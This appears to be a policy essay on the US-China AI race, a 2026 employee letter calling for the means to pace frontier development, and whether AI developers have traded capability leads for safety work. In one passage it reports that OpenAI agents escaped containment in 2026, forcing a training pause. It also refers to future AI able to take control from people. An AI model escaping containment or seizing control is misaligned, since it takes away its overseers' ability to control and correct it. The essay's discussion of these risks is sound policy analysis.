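Trump has accepted narrower agreements with China, none of which limits how fast either country develops AI. At a summit that ended shortly before those last remarks, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the American treasury secretary, although no written statement from the talks included this. Trump said that AI needed careful watching but still opposed any rules that would "control or stifle" it, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported.

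Americans also disagree about how much time their lead gives them. Lifland thinks the lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he considers necessary, so he wants an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that fear of China is a weak objection to a pause. He doubts whether Anthropic can build AI safely.

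### A request from the people in the race

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It adds that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing development across the whole frontier.

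The signatories asked for the ability to carry out a slowdown, not for the slowdown itself. That ability would require ways to check what every developer is doing. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Each could have argued that his own company should get ahead and then be careful. Their signatures suggest that they don't want to depend on that strategy, though they may still hope it works.

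Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, said that the plan would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said in September that companies worried about their unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Companies are free to do so, but in Gan's model a company that slows down alone gives up nearly all its chance of the prize and gets about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

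### Has any developer spent a lead on safety?

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has little choice.

A company can give up a commercial lead without giving up a lead in capability. If it withholds a finished model from customers, it loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one. To use a capability lead for safety, it would have to hold back its own capability research while it was ahead, let its rivals get closer, and use the time for safety work that it couldn't have done with a rival close behind. Outsiders would need to be able to confirm both that it had held back and that it had done the safety work.

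Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 meets only part of this standard, because it delayed a release rather than training. The same is true of Mythos in 2026. OpenAI did stop training that year, but only after its agents escaped, and it used the time mainly to repair its containment. A company without a lead would have needed to make the same repairs.

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run comes closer, since no accident forced it and the company chose it partly to improve alignment. But if Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the two or three days of delay that Lifland estimates would be only about 3% of its lead. If it waited 14 days for each new model throughout the period of rapid progress, it would use about 15% of the lead by the time AI research is fully automated, and about 30% by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

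None of these cases involved AI that could take control from people, so they can't show what a company would do with a lead once AI could do that. Before then, a company could offer better evidence by telling outside evaluators how far ahead it thinks it is and how much of that lead it will use for safety work. The evaluators could then check whether it kept its capability research paused as its rivals caught up.
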